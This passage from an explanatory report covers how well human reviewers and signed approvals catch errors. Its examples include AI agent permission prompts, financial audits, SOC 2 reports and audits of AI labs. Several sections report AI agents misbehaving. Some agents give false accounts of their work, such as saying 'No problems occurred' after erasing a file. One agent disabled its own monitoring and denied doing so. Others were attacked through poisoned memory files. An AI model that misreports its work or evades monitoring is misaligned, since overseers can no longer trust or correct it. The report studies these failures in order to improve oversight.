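Suppose an agent makes 100 requests and every tenth one is dangerous. If this reviewer sees all 100, an average of about 4.8 of the ten dangerous actions get through, most of them in the second half. If the guard passes on only 40 requests, including eight of the dangerous ones, spread evenly, two dangerous actions run without review. But the reviewer stays fairly fresh and misses an average of only about 0.6 of the other eight. About 2.6 dangerous actions then get through in total, so the system is safer with less review.

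This works only if the guard is reasonably good at choosing requests. If it picked the 40 at random, six dangerous actions would run without review and about 6.4 would get through in all, which is worse than asking about every request.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions by coding agents, with an AI model as the guard.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to pass on | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
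|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At all three capacities, the reviewer stops more dangerous actions when shown fewer requests. The percentages don't apply to ordinary work, because Turan chose difficult cases and labelled 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous.

Turan states that the fatigue curve is an assumption. Nobody fitted it to real reviewers, and the result that asking about everything is less safe follows from it. The reviewer in the model also never recovers, whereas Priya can take a break. Anthropic's testers give some support to the idea of a decline, but their catch rate started at about 17%, not 100%. If people catch that little when fresh, showing them fewer prompts protects very little, and most of the dangerous actions in the example above would get through either way. The quality of the prompts and of the guard would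 matter more than the number of prompts.

Users have few good ways to reduce that number. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the only alternative in commercial agents is often an automated reviewer that the user may have little or no control over. Someone then has to check the automated reviewer, which is a problem for the companies too. In setting out international priorities for AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and that their own staff may struggle to verify this oversight.

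### The agent's account of its own work

The agent usually writes a summary when it finishes the job. Priya's agent might write, "I removed unused files, and nothing else changed." The same model chose the command and wrote the summary, so the summary is not independent evidence alongside the log. If the model chose the command on the mistaken assumption that "archive" held only duplicates, the summary will probably repeat the mistake.

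Zhong and colleagues examined how agents responded in reports of actual harm or demonstrated attacks. Where the response was known, the agent carried on as though nothing were wrong in 68% of cases, admitted the damage and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%. One agent reported "No problems occurred" immediately after erasing a file. Public complaints probably over-represent such failures, but they show that an agent's reassuring summary is not proof.

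Often the agent lacks information about what its commands changed. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that shows agents which files each command has changed, and tried it on 11 tasks with hidden damage. In eight, the agents noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the changes appeared to fit the task, so the agents left them in place. Their reports on those three tasks would presumably have been wrong even with a complete list of changes.

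An agent can also make a false report just after acting against its user's interests. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had removed a program's monitoring and then told the user that it hadn't, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

Even a warning from an agent is hard to interpret. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) tested coding agents with a malicious version of the notes file they consult as they work. Some agents flagged the file as suspicious and others did not mention it, but sessions of both kinds produced insecure code. A developer who saw the warning might reasonably have assumed the agent had then avoided the problem.

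Anthropic designed its classifier to see the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because an agent could otherwise argue that the user had already agreed to something. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the output of its commands, the classifier did worse on actions that went beyond the user's instructions. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 39.1% of practitioners said they checked an agent's work with another tool or agent. A second agent helps less if it starts from the first one's summary, because the summary would prime its judgment.

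In Priya's case, a list of deleted files that the computer made as the command ran is better evidence than anything the agent writes afterwards. The list can show that 4,000 photographs were deleted at 11:20, even if the agent's summary is wrong, but it can't show whether she understood what she was approving at 11:19.

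## Financial and security certificates built on other people's signatures

An approval in an AI agent's log usually matters only for the action it allows. Company accounts and computer security often use layered attestation, in which one person's approval becomes the evidence for a second person's certificate, which becomes the evidence for a third. An investor or customer may therefore be relying on several honest people who all relied on a manager who approved the work without reviewing it.

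### One signature and the certificates above it

Suppose a publicly traded American company sells garden furniture to hotels through 40 branches. Each month, software lists the unpaid bills at every branch and estimates how much will be paid. Leila manages one of the branches. She is supposed to check the list for customers who are unlikely to pay, then sign it. In December, a hotel group that owes $600,000 goes bankrupt, but the software still estimates that it will pay in full. Leila signs the list without opening it.

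In January she signs a letter to head office about her branch's figures. The chief financial officer receives 40 of these letters and certifies the company's accounts. A careless outside auditor draws a sample of the monthly lists, finds a signature on each and concludes that the reviews took place. An investor reads the annual report and buys shares.

| Signer | Claim | What the signer looked at |
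|---|---|---|
| Leila, in December | She reviewed the list of unpaid bills | Nothing |
| Leila, in January | Her branch's controls worked, and she knows of no errors | Her own sign-offs |
| Chief financial officer | The accounts are fair and the company's controls are effective | Forty letters and the company's totals |
| Outside auditor | The company's controls are effective | A sample of sign-offs, among other things |

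This can happen without anyone above Leila lying. The claim grows from one list to a whole company, and the signers become more senior and better known. An investor who would not have trusted a branch manager's glance at a list may well trust a large audit firm, even though the firm knows no more about the hotel group than Leila did.

Someone who only confirms that Leila signed can't catch an error in her list, so the four signatures together stop no more of these errors than she does, even though they look like four checks.

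The chief financial officer will probably check the company's totals too. If customers owe the company $80 million, the hotel group's debt is 0.75% of that, which could easily go unnoticed among the normal monthly changes. Checking the totals can reveal a huge error, or many small ones in the same direction, but probably not this one.

The number of letters adds to the problem. If each branch manager's letter has a 95% chance of being true, and the managers act independently, the chance that all 40 are true is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. A few false letters needn't make the accounts far wrong, since most will concern small sums or figures that happen to be right. But managers at one company share the same deadlines and software, so they may well stop checking at the same time.

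### What executives certify

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after huge accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Some of the executives involved said they had not known the figures were false, so Section 302 requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each quarterly and annual report personally. They certify that they have reviewed the report and that, based on their knowledge, it fairly presents the company's finances and contains no material falsehood, meaning one important enough to matter to an investor. They also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls, the routines that should prevent or catch errors, such as Leila's monthly check.

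Under section 906, an executive who certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the false certification is wilful. Section 404 requires management to assess the controls over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls.

The executives certify the annual report "based on their knowledge." The chief financial officer has read the report and has never heard of the hotel group's bankruptcy, so this part of the certificate is true even though the accounts are wrong. Some qualification of this kind is unavoidable, because nobody can check every entry in a large company's books. The Act limits executives' ability to stay uninformed on purpose by making them responsible for controls that bring them important information from the rest of the company.

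Many companies meet this duty partly through sub-certification, in which lower-level managers sign letters modelled on the executives' certificate. The Act does not require these letters. A good letter gives Leila a natural occasion to report bad news, especially if she is asked to name problems rather than just sign. It also makes her personally answerable, which might prompt her to open the list.

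Because the criminal penalties depend on what an executive knew, a file of 40 clean letters also helps an executive argue good faith, whether or not any of the managers checked anything. Leila has a reason to send a clean letter too, since reporting a problem brings questions from head office. Army officers told Wong and Gerras about a similar choice between admitting a shortfall and signing. An executive who receives 40 clean letters every quarter therefore can't tell whether the branches have no problems or the managers have stopped reporting them.

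### Why a sign-off is weak evidence for an auditor

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for the auditors of listed companies and inspects their work. Its staff call a check like Leila's a management review control. In October 2013 they published Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11, about problems that inspectors often found in audits of internal controls. *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2013 Audit Cycle* (2013), from the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, summarises the alert. It says that verifying that someone signed off a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the control is effective, and that asking management is not sufficient either. An auditor would typically look at how the reviewer found and investigated significant differences, and at what the reviewer concluded.

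The signature would be inadequate even if every manager were diligent, because a real review can be too coarse to catch the error. Suppose Leila reads the list every month but investigates only customers who owe more than $1 million. Her attestation is true, but the $600,000 debt still gets through. The alert therefore directs auditors to a review's precision, which depends on details the signature doesn't record, such as how much the figures are combined and how large a difference must be before the reviewer investigates it.

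Leila also depends on the software that produces her list. If the software omits the hotel group by mistake, she can read every line and find nothing wrong. When a review uses a computer-generated report, the summary advises auditors to test the controls over the report's accuracy and completeness as well as the review itself.

An auditor also may not infer from error-free accounts that a review works, but has to test the review directly. Leila's unopened lists may all have been correct until December, and an auditor who found those debts in order might wrongly credit her for their accuracy.

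The PCAOB's current standard on these audits, *AS 2201* (2007), ranks tests of a control by how much evidence they ordinarily provide. From least to most, these are asking people about the control, watching them perform it, inspecting documents, and repeating the check (re-performance). Amendments due on 15 December 2026 affect a paragraph on planning and add one at the end, but don't change this ranking.

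Leila's signature is evidence mainly that she signed. Looking at it counts as inspecting a document, the second-strongest kind of test, but an inspection can only be as informative as the document. Notes of her calls to customers who had fallen behind would be more useful. An auditor who went through the December list again with the bankruptcy notices would find the $600,000 error that she had signed off on.

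Under the standard, a missing review is a defect even if it has caused no harm. The auditor judges a weak control by whether it could reasonably fail to stop an error and how large that error might be. A company can therefore have a "material weakness", the most serious category, even when its accounts are correct. By this reasoning, Dana's office would fail an audit because of her 96 correct but unreviewed letters.

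The standard also limits how far one person may rely on another's work. An outside auditor may use tests done by the company's own staff, but only after assessing their competence and objectivity, and must do more of the work personally as the risk rises. The 2013 summary adds that auditors should test the work they use. If everyone followed these rules, Leila's empty signature would probably not pass the audit.

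PCAOB (2024) reported that in about 40% of the audits its inspectors reviewed in 2022, the auditor had not obtained enough appropriate evidence for at least one opinion it gave. The accounts themselves may still have been correct, and the rate for all audits may be lower because inspectors choose many audits that look risky. Inspections in 2025 found significantly fewer such failures than those in 2024, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

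An audit report also needs a second signature, from an engagement quality reviewer outside the audit team who must evaluate the team's main judgements before the firm issues the report. In December 2013 the PCAOB found that this reviewer should have caught the deficiency in a number of deficient audits. At BF Borgers, the review sometimes did not take place at all.

### BF Borgers and the copied audit files

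BF Borgers was a Colorado audit firm whose clients were mostly small listed companies. In May 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, charged the firm and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, with fraud. SEC (2024) describes failures in audits and reviews that companies included in more than 1,500 filings between January 2021 and June 2023.

An auditor's workpapers record what the audit team examined and what it concluded. The SEC found that, at Borgers's direction, staff copied the workpapers from a client's previous audit and passed them off as new. Securities Lawyer 101's *SEC Permanently Bans BF Borgers and Its Owner Benjamin Borgers* explains that staff updated the balance-sheet and completion dates and copied the other details of the work done. The files regularly described planning meetings that never took place.

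The approvals were false too. One staff member used several usernames to sign off all of an audit's workpapers within seconds, according to Winston & Strawn's *SEC Charges Audit Firm BF Borgers With Fraud*, a law firm's account of the order. The sign-offs appeared under the names of the partner in charge, the engagement quality reviewer and a staff auditor, according to LGWM Law, another firm. A file could thus show approvals from three people when one person had entered them all.

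The firm's work appeared in filings by 369 clients during this period. At least 75% of those filings contained audits or reviews that did not meet PCAOB standards. More than 500 filings included an audit report falsely stating that the firm had followed those standards. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million, and both accepted permanent suspension from practising before the SEC. They neither admitted nor denied the findings.

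Inside the firm, this was closer to forgery than to detachment, since one person signed as several. But BF Borgers, a registered firm, did issue the audit reports that clients received, and a client who checked would have confirmed this. The false names appeared only in the workpapers, which investors never see.

The BF Borgers case also shows that looking for more than a signature may not be enough. An inspector who asked the firm for evidence behind a sign-off would have received pages describing meetings, procedures and conclusions. Each page might have been convincing alone, because it described work that someone may have done in an earlier year. The timestamps, or a comparison with the previous year's file, would have revealed the copying.

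The SEC's announcement is about the audits and includes no count of clients whose accounts turned out to be wrong. Many of the accounts may have been accurate, but every client needed a new auditor once the firm was suspended, and investors had to question figures that perhaps no one had checked.

### What a SOC 2 report is

Companies also want assurance about the businesses that store their data. A hospital that sends patient records to a software supplier can't easily inspect the supplier's computers, so it asks for a SOC 2 report. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a family of reports designed by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). An independent accountant examines the supplier's security controls, such as removing a former employee's access, and gives an opinion on them. People often call the supplier "SOC 2 certified", but the AICPA tells readers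 of the Journal of Accountancy not to treat the report as a certification.

In a Type 1 report, the accountant considers whether the controls are suitably designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period. For example, the *SOC 2 Report for the Discourse Software as a Service (SaaS) System* (2026) from Civilized Discourse Construction Kit, which runs online forums, covers the year to 31 May 2026.

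The supplier's management describes the system and signs an assertion that the description is accurate. The accountant then tests the controls, records each test and its result, and writes the opinion at the front of the report. The opinion has value because someone other than the supplier did the testing.

The accounting firm KPMG notes in *Beyond compliance high quality SOC audits* that financial auditors also rely on SOC reports when they audit company accounts. When a company rents its accounting software over the internet, auditors often use a SOC 1 report, which concerns financial reporting, in place of the thorough testing they used to do on systems the company ran itself. If Leila's list comes from such software, her company's auditor may be relying on a second auditor, hired by the supplier, for the list's accuracy.

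Preparing for a SOC 2 examination used to take months of spreadsheets and screenshots, and software companies now sell tools that speed it up. In February 2026, the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* reported accountants' warnings that the push for high-volume, cheap reports might reduce quality and objectivity. Allegations about one of the software companies became public the following month.

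### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a start-up that investors had valued at $300 million, promised to get clients through security audits in days. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026), an anonymous writer who claims to work for a former client, accused the company of selling fake compliance. DeepDelver based much of the case on a spreadsheet that Delve had accidentally left open to the public, with links to hundreds of draft audit reports.

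DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports in the leak and searched them for sentences that should differ between companies. One sentence about scanning devices for threats appeared in 493 of them, and so did an oddly worded description of the clients' computer systems. Some drafts had blanks where the client's description, diagram and signature belonged, but already contained the auditor's tests, results and favourable opinion. In others, someone had typed "sdf" or "g" as the company's name, and the software had still produced a report.

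The most telling reports are the 259 Type 2 reports, all of which stated that the auditor could not test the deletion of former customers' data because no customer had left during the period. All of them also reported no significant changes to people or roles and no security incidents, in a sentence missing the same word each time. Even if 98% of companies kept every customer through such a period, the chance that all 259 did so would be only about 0.5% (0.98²⁵⁹), assuming each company's result is independent of the others'.

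DeepDelver also alleges that the audit firms signed these reports without testing anything. The evidence is less direct. It includes drafts with an audit firm's licence number already printed in them, and a report with one firm's cover and another firm's number. DeepDelver compared a few drafts with the final versions and found the same text, apart from a digital signature.

DeepDelver's account of being a Delve client shows how a false statement can reach a company's customers. DeepDelver's company knew that its ready-made security policies were inaccurate but adopted them anyway because rewriting them would have taken a week. It also accepted minutes of board meetings that had not happened. When a prospective customer sent a security questionnaire, Delve's AI tool answered about 70% of the questions, taking many of the answers from the policies. The customer then received specific assurances,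 including one about a 200-hour test by hired hackers that had never taken place. Some customers asked to see the evidence, and the company lost deals as a result. Others, DeepDelver writes, never opened the report and just ticked a box of their own.

### Delve's answer

Delve denies all of this. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company says that it does not issue compliance reports. According to Delve, its software collects information, gives auditors access to the evidence and provides a draft report for the client to edit, and licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report. Delve also says that the pre-filled minutes and policies are templates for clients to correct, and that similar wording is normal because most clients adopt the same standard controls. In a video on 3 April, the founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign", according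 to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

Standard controls would explain much of the repetition. Nearly every software company should remove the access of people who leave, and descriptions of that control will tend to be similar. A template might also contain provisional results for the auditor to replace. The drafts therefore can't prove that nobody tested the controls, and DeepDelver's comparison includes too few final reports to show whether anyone did.

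But templates do not explain why 259 companies would all have the same events, or none. If the auditors did their own tests, some of the final reports should mention a departed customer or a new head of security. Delve could answer much of the criticism by publishing such examples with the clients' permission, or the auditors could show their workpapers. Delve's response doesn't address the claim that the drafts contained conclusions before the clients had described their systems.

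Even by Delve's own account, the client has a draft report before the auditor tests anything. If that draft already includes favourable results, the auditor's check is primed, like that of a nurse who hears "ten and a half mil" before looking at the chart.

A client's customer could not have noticed that hundreds of other reports contained the same results, because SOC 2 reports are confidential. The Discourse report, for example, restricts its readership to people with a suitable knowledge of the service. DeepDelver could compare the reports only because of the leak.

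The AICPA has since asked its peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' work, to make this comparison. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes an alert from May 2026, which does not name Delve. According to the alert, a firm's engagements do not meet professional standards if they ignore each client's risks and have identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. A single file is often not enough to reveal this, so when the timetable looks unreasonably short or there are other warning signs, reviewers may pick about five engagements led by different partners and compare them with one another and with the previous year's. An inspector who had done this at BF Borgers might have found the copied files sooner.

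This guidance weakens the defence that similarity is normal. It may be normal for two clients to have the same list of controls, but an auditor still has to decide how to test them at each client. That responsibility lies with the auditor, however, and Delve maintains that it is not an auditor. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements* (2026) warns about deals with software vendors that limit auditors' freedom to set the scope and timing of the work, obtain evidence or report deficiencies.

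The allegations remain unproven. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, which one founder described as "parting ways". Analytics Drift reported that no regulator had taken formal action as of 4 April 2026. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a strongly partisan account, mentions a class action. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) states that if the allegations are accurate, hundreds of companies may be relying on attestations that do not reflect real testing.

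### Outside auditors for AI companies

The makers of the most capable AI systems are about to get their own auditors. Officials from the Trump administration's AI task force met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 3 December 2026, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December, each company must have both an internal team and an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The deadlines are part of a voluntary accord that the companies signed in September, and there is no penalty for missing them.

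These auditors will have the same problem as Leila's. Suppose one of the companies uses a monitoring model to flag suspicious behaviour by its AI agents. Every week an engineer signs a form confirming that she has read the flagged sessions. Each quarter the head of safety certifies the monitoring based on that quarter's 13 forms, and the board reviews the certificate. An auditor who finds all 13 forms can tell that the engineer signed every week, but not whether she read the sessions.

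By the PCAOB's reasoning, the auditor should ask which sessions the engineer opened, what worried her about any of them and what she did next. Better still, the auditor could read some of the sessions and compare conclusions with hers. The monitoring model also needs testing, because the engineer never sees sessions it fails to flag, just as Leila never sees debts the software leaves off her list.

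The value of an audit will depend heavily on the auditor's access. A company will choose and pay its auditor, as companies do in financial audits, and it controls access to the logs, models and staff that the auditor needs. An honest auditor who may see only summaries and signed forms could still certify a process in which no real review takes place.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies have until January to agree on standards for their internal controls, so some of the auditors may start work before anyone has decided whether a signed form is enough.

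## What a signed record tells an auditor, and which tests tell more

An auditor who visits an AI company, a bank or Dana's benefits office can usually get the approval log easily. The log records how many items people approved and how many they sent back. Those counts aren't enough to judge the review, because two offices can have almost the same approval rate even when one lets through more than four times as many errors as the other.

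### From the approval rate to the error rate

Suppose Dana's office handles 10,000 drafts, of which 2% (p), or 200, are wrong. A caseworker who compares a wrong draft with the payslip spots the mistake 80% of the time (d). To keep the sums simple, assume that caseworkers never send back a correct draft.

If they review every draft, they catch 160 of the 200 mistakes and miss 40. The office then sends 9,840 letters, of which 0.41% are wrong. If they review one draft in ten, with no hint of which ones are wrong, they open about 20 of the wrong drafts and catch 16. The office sends 9,984 letters, and 184 of them (1.84%) are wrong.

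The same steps give a general formula. Reviewers stop a share rd of the defects, so items that are both defective and approved make up p(1 − rd) of the total. Only the defects they catch go back, so approved items of every kind make up 1 − prd. Dividing the first by the second gives the share of approved items that are defective:

p(1 − rd) / (1 − prd)

| Share of drafts reviewed (r) | Approval rate | Approved letters that are wrong |
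|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.40% | 0.41% |
| 50% | 99.20% | 1.21% |
| 10% | 99.84% | 1.84% |
| 0% | 100% | 2.00% |

Cutting reviews by nine-tenths raises the approval rate by only 1.44 percentage points, to 99.84%. An auditor with the old figures would notice that refusals had fallen from 160 to 16, but might conclude that the software had improved. Better software could produce the same figures. If only 0.2% of drafts were wrong and staff reviewed every draft, they would catch 16 of the 20 mistakes and the approval rate would also be 99.84%, but only four wrong letters would go out instead of 184.

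A high approval rate may therefore reflect good work. If a manager argues that it does, the auditor cannot confirm or refute the claim from the log, because the approval rate depends only on the product of p, r and d. The auditor needs evidence from outside the log about at least one of them.

### What 59 signatures can support

Suppose an auditor draws 59 letters at random and finds an approval on every one. If 5% of all the letters lacked an approval, the chance of finding approvals on all 59 would be 0.95⁵⁹, just under 5%. The auditor can therefore state with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the letters lack an approval. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, gives the general rule that after k checks without a failure, the highest plausible failure rate at that confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/k). For 59 checks, this is 4.95%.

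The rule covers only what the auditor checked, which here was whether an approval existed. All 59 letters would carry one whether the staff had reviewed every draft, one in ten or none, so finding 59 approvals is no evidence for any of these. A bigger sample doesn't help, because 299 signed letters would only let the auditor claim that fewer than 1% lack an approval.

In *Aviation Security* (2016), GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that staff at nine airports used "read and sign" binders, in which screeners sign to confirm that they have read a change in procedure. Screeners told the auditors that this did not ensure they understood how to apply the change. Someone who sampled the binders could find every signature in place without learning whether the screeners had that understanding.

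### Time available for each signature

The simplest useful test divides the signer's working hours by the number of signatures. One Cigna doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a month, according to ProPublica. A 160-hour month has 576,000 seconds, so the doctor had at most 9.6 seconds for each denial, even with no breaks and no other work. Two colleagues had more than 80,000 and more than 63,000 denials on the same internal scorecard for the first two months of 2022. At the same working hours, they had at most 14.4 and 18.3 seconds per denial.

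These limits depend on the scorecard's counts being right and on each doctor having signed personally, but not on the average of 1.2 seconds, which Cigna disputes.

Whether 9.6 seconds is enough depends on how long the defect takes to find. Lijo borrows a formula from the theory of searching for hidden objects, in which the chance of finding a defect within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. If κ is five minutes, a figure Lijo uses for illustration, a reviewer has a 3% chance of finding the defect in 9.6 seconds and a 91% chance in 12 minutes.

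Review times can also vary widely around an average. The same doctor could have spent five minutes on each of 1,000 claims, leaving 4.7 seconds for each of the other 59,000.

The larger problem is that elapsed time does not measure attention. A calculation like this can show that there was too little time for a review, but not that a review took place when there was enough. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search 1,420 displays each for a letter T among Ls. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or about something else. People whose minds had wandered were less accurate and took longer to report that there was no T, so an auditor judging by time alone would have thought they were being more careful.

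For the same reason, a minimum time per item is a poor safeguard. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite earlier work in which making people search longer did not reduce misses in a difficult task. The longer delays Yu and colleagues found in code review also don't prove that reviewers were careful.

### Logs of opening and reading

Software can record whether Dana opened the payslip, how long it was on her screen and whether she scrolled to the pay period. If she opened 250 payslips for 1,000 drafts, her review rate can't be above 25% for mistakes she could find only by checking the payslip, unless she saw the others some other way. Such a log is easy to keep, but somebody has to switch it on beforehand, and staff who know about it can open and close each file without reading it.

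Even a conscientious signer may open a file without fully examining it. Eye-tracking studies cited in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* suggest that in more than a third of missed cancers, the radiologist never looked directly at the area around the cancer. The radiologist had the image open and was working on it, so a log that treats opened files as reviewed would include all of these cases.

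More detailed tracking would be intrusive, and telling people where they haven't looked doesn't seem to make them search better. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe experiments in which searchers learned from an eye tracker which parts of a display they had not yet looked at, but did not search more thoroughly.

### Runs of approvals and changes over time

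Fifty approvals in a row give an auditor little evidence that a signer isn't reviewing the drafts. At the rates in the first example, a caseworker who reviews every draft sends back 1.6% of them, so the chance of 50 approvals in a row is 0.984⁵⁰, or 45%. The chance drops below 5% only at 186 in a row.

Even then, the auditor must choose where to start counting before looking at the log. In 10,000 decisions, this careful caseworker would send back about 160 drafts, and by chance about eight of those refusals would be followed by at least 186 approvals in a row. An auditor who searches the log for the longest run will find one that long for almost anybody. And if only 0.2% of drafts were wrong, a careful reviewer would have a 74% chance of approving 186 in a row.

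Trends in refusals are equally ambiguous, as they were for the code reviewers. A sudden drop on the day of a software update suggests that the drafts improved, but staff who heard about the update may also have started checking less carefully.

An auditor learns more by comparing the number of decisions with the number of people available to check them. *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, an opinion piece in Insurance Thought Leadership, describes an insurer whose decisions grow from 1,000 a week to 5,000 after it introduces AI, while its review team stays the same size. If the team can check 100 a week, its coverage falls from 10% to 2%, although the insurer can still document the same review process.

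### Blind re-review of a sample

Auditors can also repeat the review. In a blind re-review, a competent person receives a random sample of approved items, without the original approval or any notes, and works out the answer independently. If the re-reviewer knew that Dana had approved the letter, the check would be primed. The PCAOB ranks re-performance as the strongest kind of test.

An auditor can combine the result with the log to estimate rd. Suppose the staff sent back 16 drafts out of 10,000 and approved 9,984. The auditor has 2,000 of the approved letters re-reviewed and finds 37 mistakes, which suggests about 185 in all the approved letters. The staff therefore caught about 16 of 201 mistakes, or 8%. The auditor could not have calculated this rate from the approvals alone, and can use it to respond to a manager who attributes the high approval rate to good drafts.

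Small samples are much less informative when defects are rare. An auditor who re-reviewed only 59 letters would have a 79% chance of finding no mistakes if the staff had reviewed every draft, and a 33% chance if they had reviewed one in ten. Finding no mistakes would therefore be only slight evidence that the staff had reviewed every draft. In 2,000 letters, the expected numbers of mistakes are about 8 and 37, which are much easier to tell apart, but re-reviewing that many letters would take 400 hours at twelve minutes each.

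Re-reviewers also make mistakes, and they disagree with each other. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three experts judged 280 pieces of AI-assisted social science without knowing how each was produced. Their agreement averaged 0.67 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two people would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.67 means they agree about 84% of the time.

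Comparing a payslip with a letter leaves less room for opinion, but even a low rate of false alarms matters. If re-reviewers wrongly marked 2% of the correct letters as mistaken, they would add about 39 false alarms to the 37 real mistakes. Someone should check each reported mistake against the payslip before anyone uses the total.

A manager who thinks the drafts are good enough to send without review can test that as well, by having people check a sample of drafts before anyone approves them. Lijo works through a case in which finding a mistake takes 5 minutes on average, fixing it takes 10, and dealing with one that slips through takes 600. In that case, checking is not worthwhile if fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. To establish with 95% confidence that the error rate is that low, an office would need to check 352 drafts and find no mistakes. An office that got this result could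 reasonably stop reviewing, provided it also stopped telling tenants that a caseworker had reviewed their letters.

### Tracing failures back to their approvals

When an organisation discovers a mistake, it can look up who approved it and what that person had seen. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies do this routinely for work that AI has produced. For each defect, they would record how serious it was, how long it took to find, whether and how a person had reviewed the work, and how much AI had helped with the review.

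This takes less work than re-reviewing thousands of sound items, because somebody usually has to investigate the failure anyway. But it depends on failures becoming visible. If one wrong letter in 20 leads to a complaint, Dana's office would hear about two mistakes when its staff review every draft and about nine when they review one in ten. It might hear about none if most of the mistakes were overpayments, which people are less likely to report.

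A failure also doesn't prove that the person who approved the item skipped the review. In *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer*, researchers in Norway re-examined the earlier mammograms of 1,225 women whose breast cancer had shown up at a later screening. They found that 22% of the cancers had been obvious on the earlier images and 32% had left slight or unspecific signs. The other 46% had left no visible sign, so a more careful first reading would not have found them.

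Those researchers knew where each cancer had later appeared, which makes a faint mark look more significant than it did at the time. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, cite estimates of missed cancers that range from 10% to 35%, depending on whether the person re-reading the old image knows about the later one. To correct for this, an investigator can mix the failed items with sound ones and have them reviewed by someone who doesn't know which are which.

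### How to plant errors safely

An auditor who seeds errors doesn't have to estimate how many there are. US airports project images of fictitious weapons onto X-rays of real luggage, and clinical laboratories have to process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patient samples. Over nine months in a hospital, Evans and colleagues slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists.

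AI companies have started testing their automated monitors this way, but apparently not the human reviewers behind them. In November, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, that no comparable test of the reviewers had been run or publicly shared. (Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers concerned people using its coding agent.) Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws across all the work of a company's AI agents and counting how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers. They estimate that less than 0.01% of the agents' activity reaches human safety reviewers, so a test that began with flagged cases would miss most of the places where a flaw can escape.

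In Dana's office, a test with 50 seeds might go like this:

1. Choose the defects. Mistakes that have reached tenants before are a good source, in roughly the proportions in which they happened. Some should be omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. Together the systems found 93, and all seven that they missed were pieces of information that Litvak had deleted.
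2. Decide in advance how long the test will run and what counts as a catch. Sending a draft back because of a misspelt street name shouldn't count if the planted error is in the income.
3. Build complete cases. Evans and colleagues gave each mammogram a fictitious name, date of birth and number, with a suitable medical history. Somebody outside the test should confirm that a reviewer could find the error from what is on the screen.
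4. Prepare some sound cases in the same way. Otherwise a caseworker could score well by refusing everything, or anything that looks invented.
5. Block the consequences before the first seed goes in. The payment and posting systems need a list of the seeded case numbers, and somebody should try the block on a dummy case. A seeded flaw in software belongs in a copy that can't reach users.
6. Tell the staff that the office runs such tests, but not when or on which cases, and place the seeds at random. The radiologists had agreed in writing to take part, and none reported recognising an inserted case.
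7. Reveal each seed after the decision and remove it. At the end, someone accounts for all 50, confirms that no money or letters went out, and takes the test cases out of the ordinary statistics.

Planted test cases are dangerous when reviewers miss them, because the office's other systems will then treat them as approved. Evans and colleagues kept all their test cases out of the hospital's official reports, and revealed that a case was a test only when a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report on it.

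### Seven caught out of fifty

Suppose the caseworkers catch 7 of the 50 seeds, or 14%. With so few seeds, the 95% interval is wide, from about 6% to 27%, but all of it is well below the 80% that the office would expect from full review. If 2% of drafts are wrong, the formula gives a share of wrong letters of about 1.7%, and between 1.5% and 1.9% across the interval. To narrow the estimated catch rate to about five points either way, the office would need around 185 seeds.

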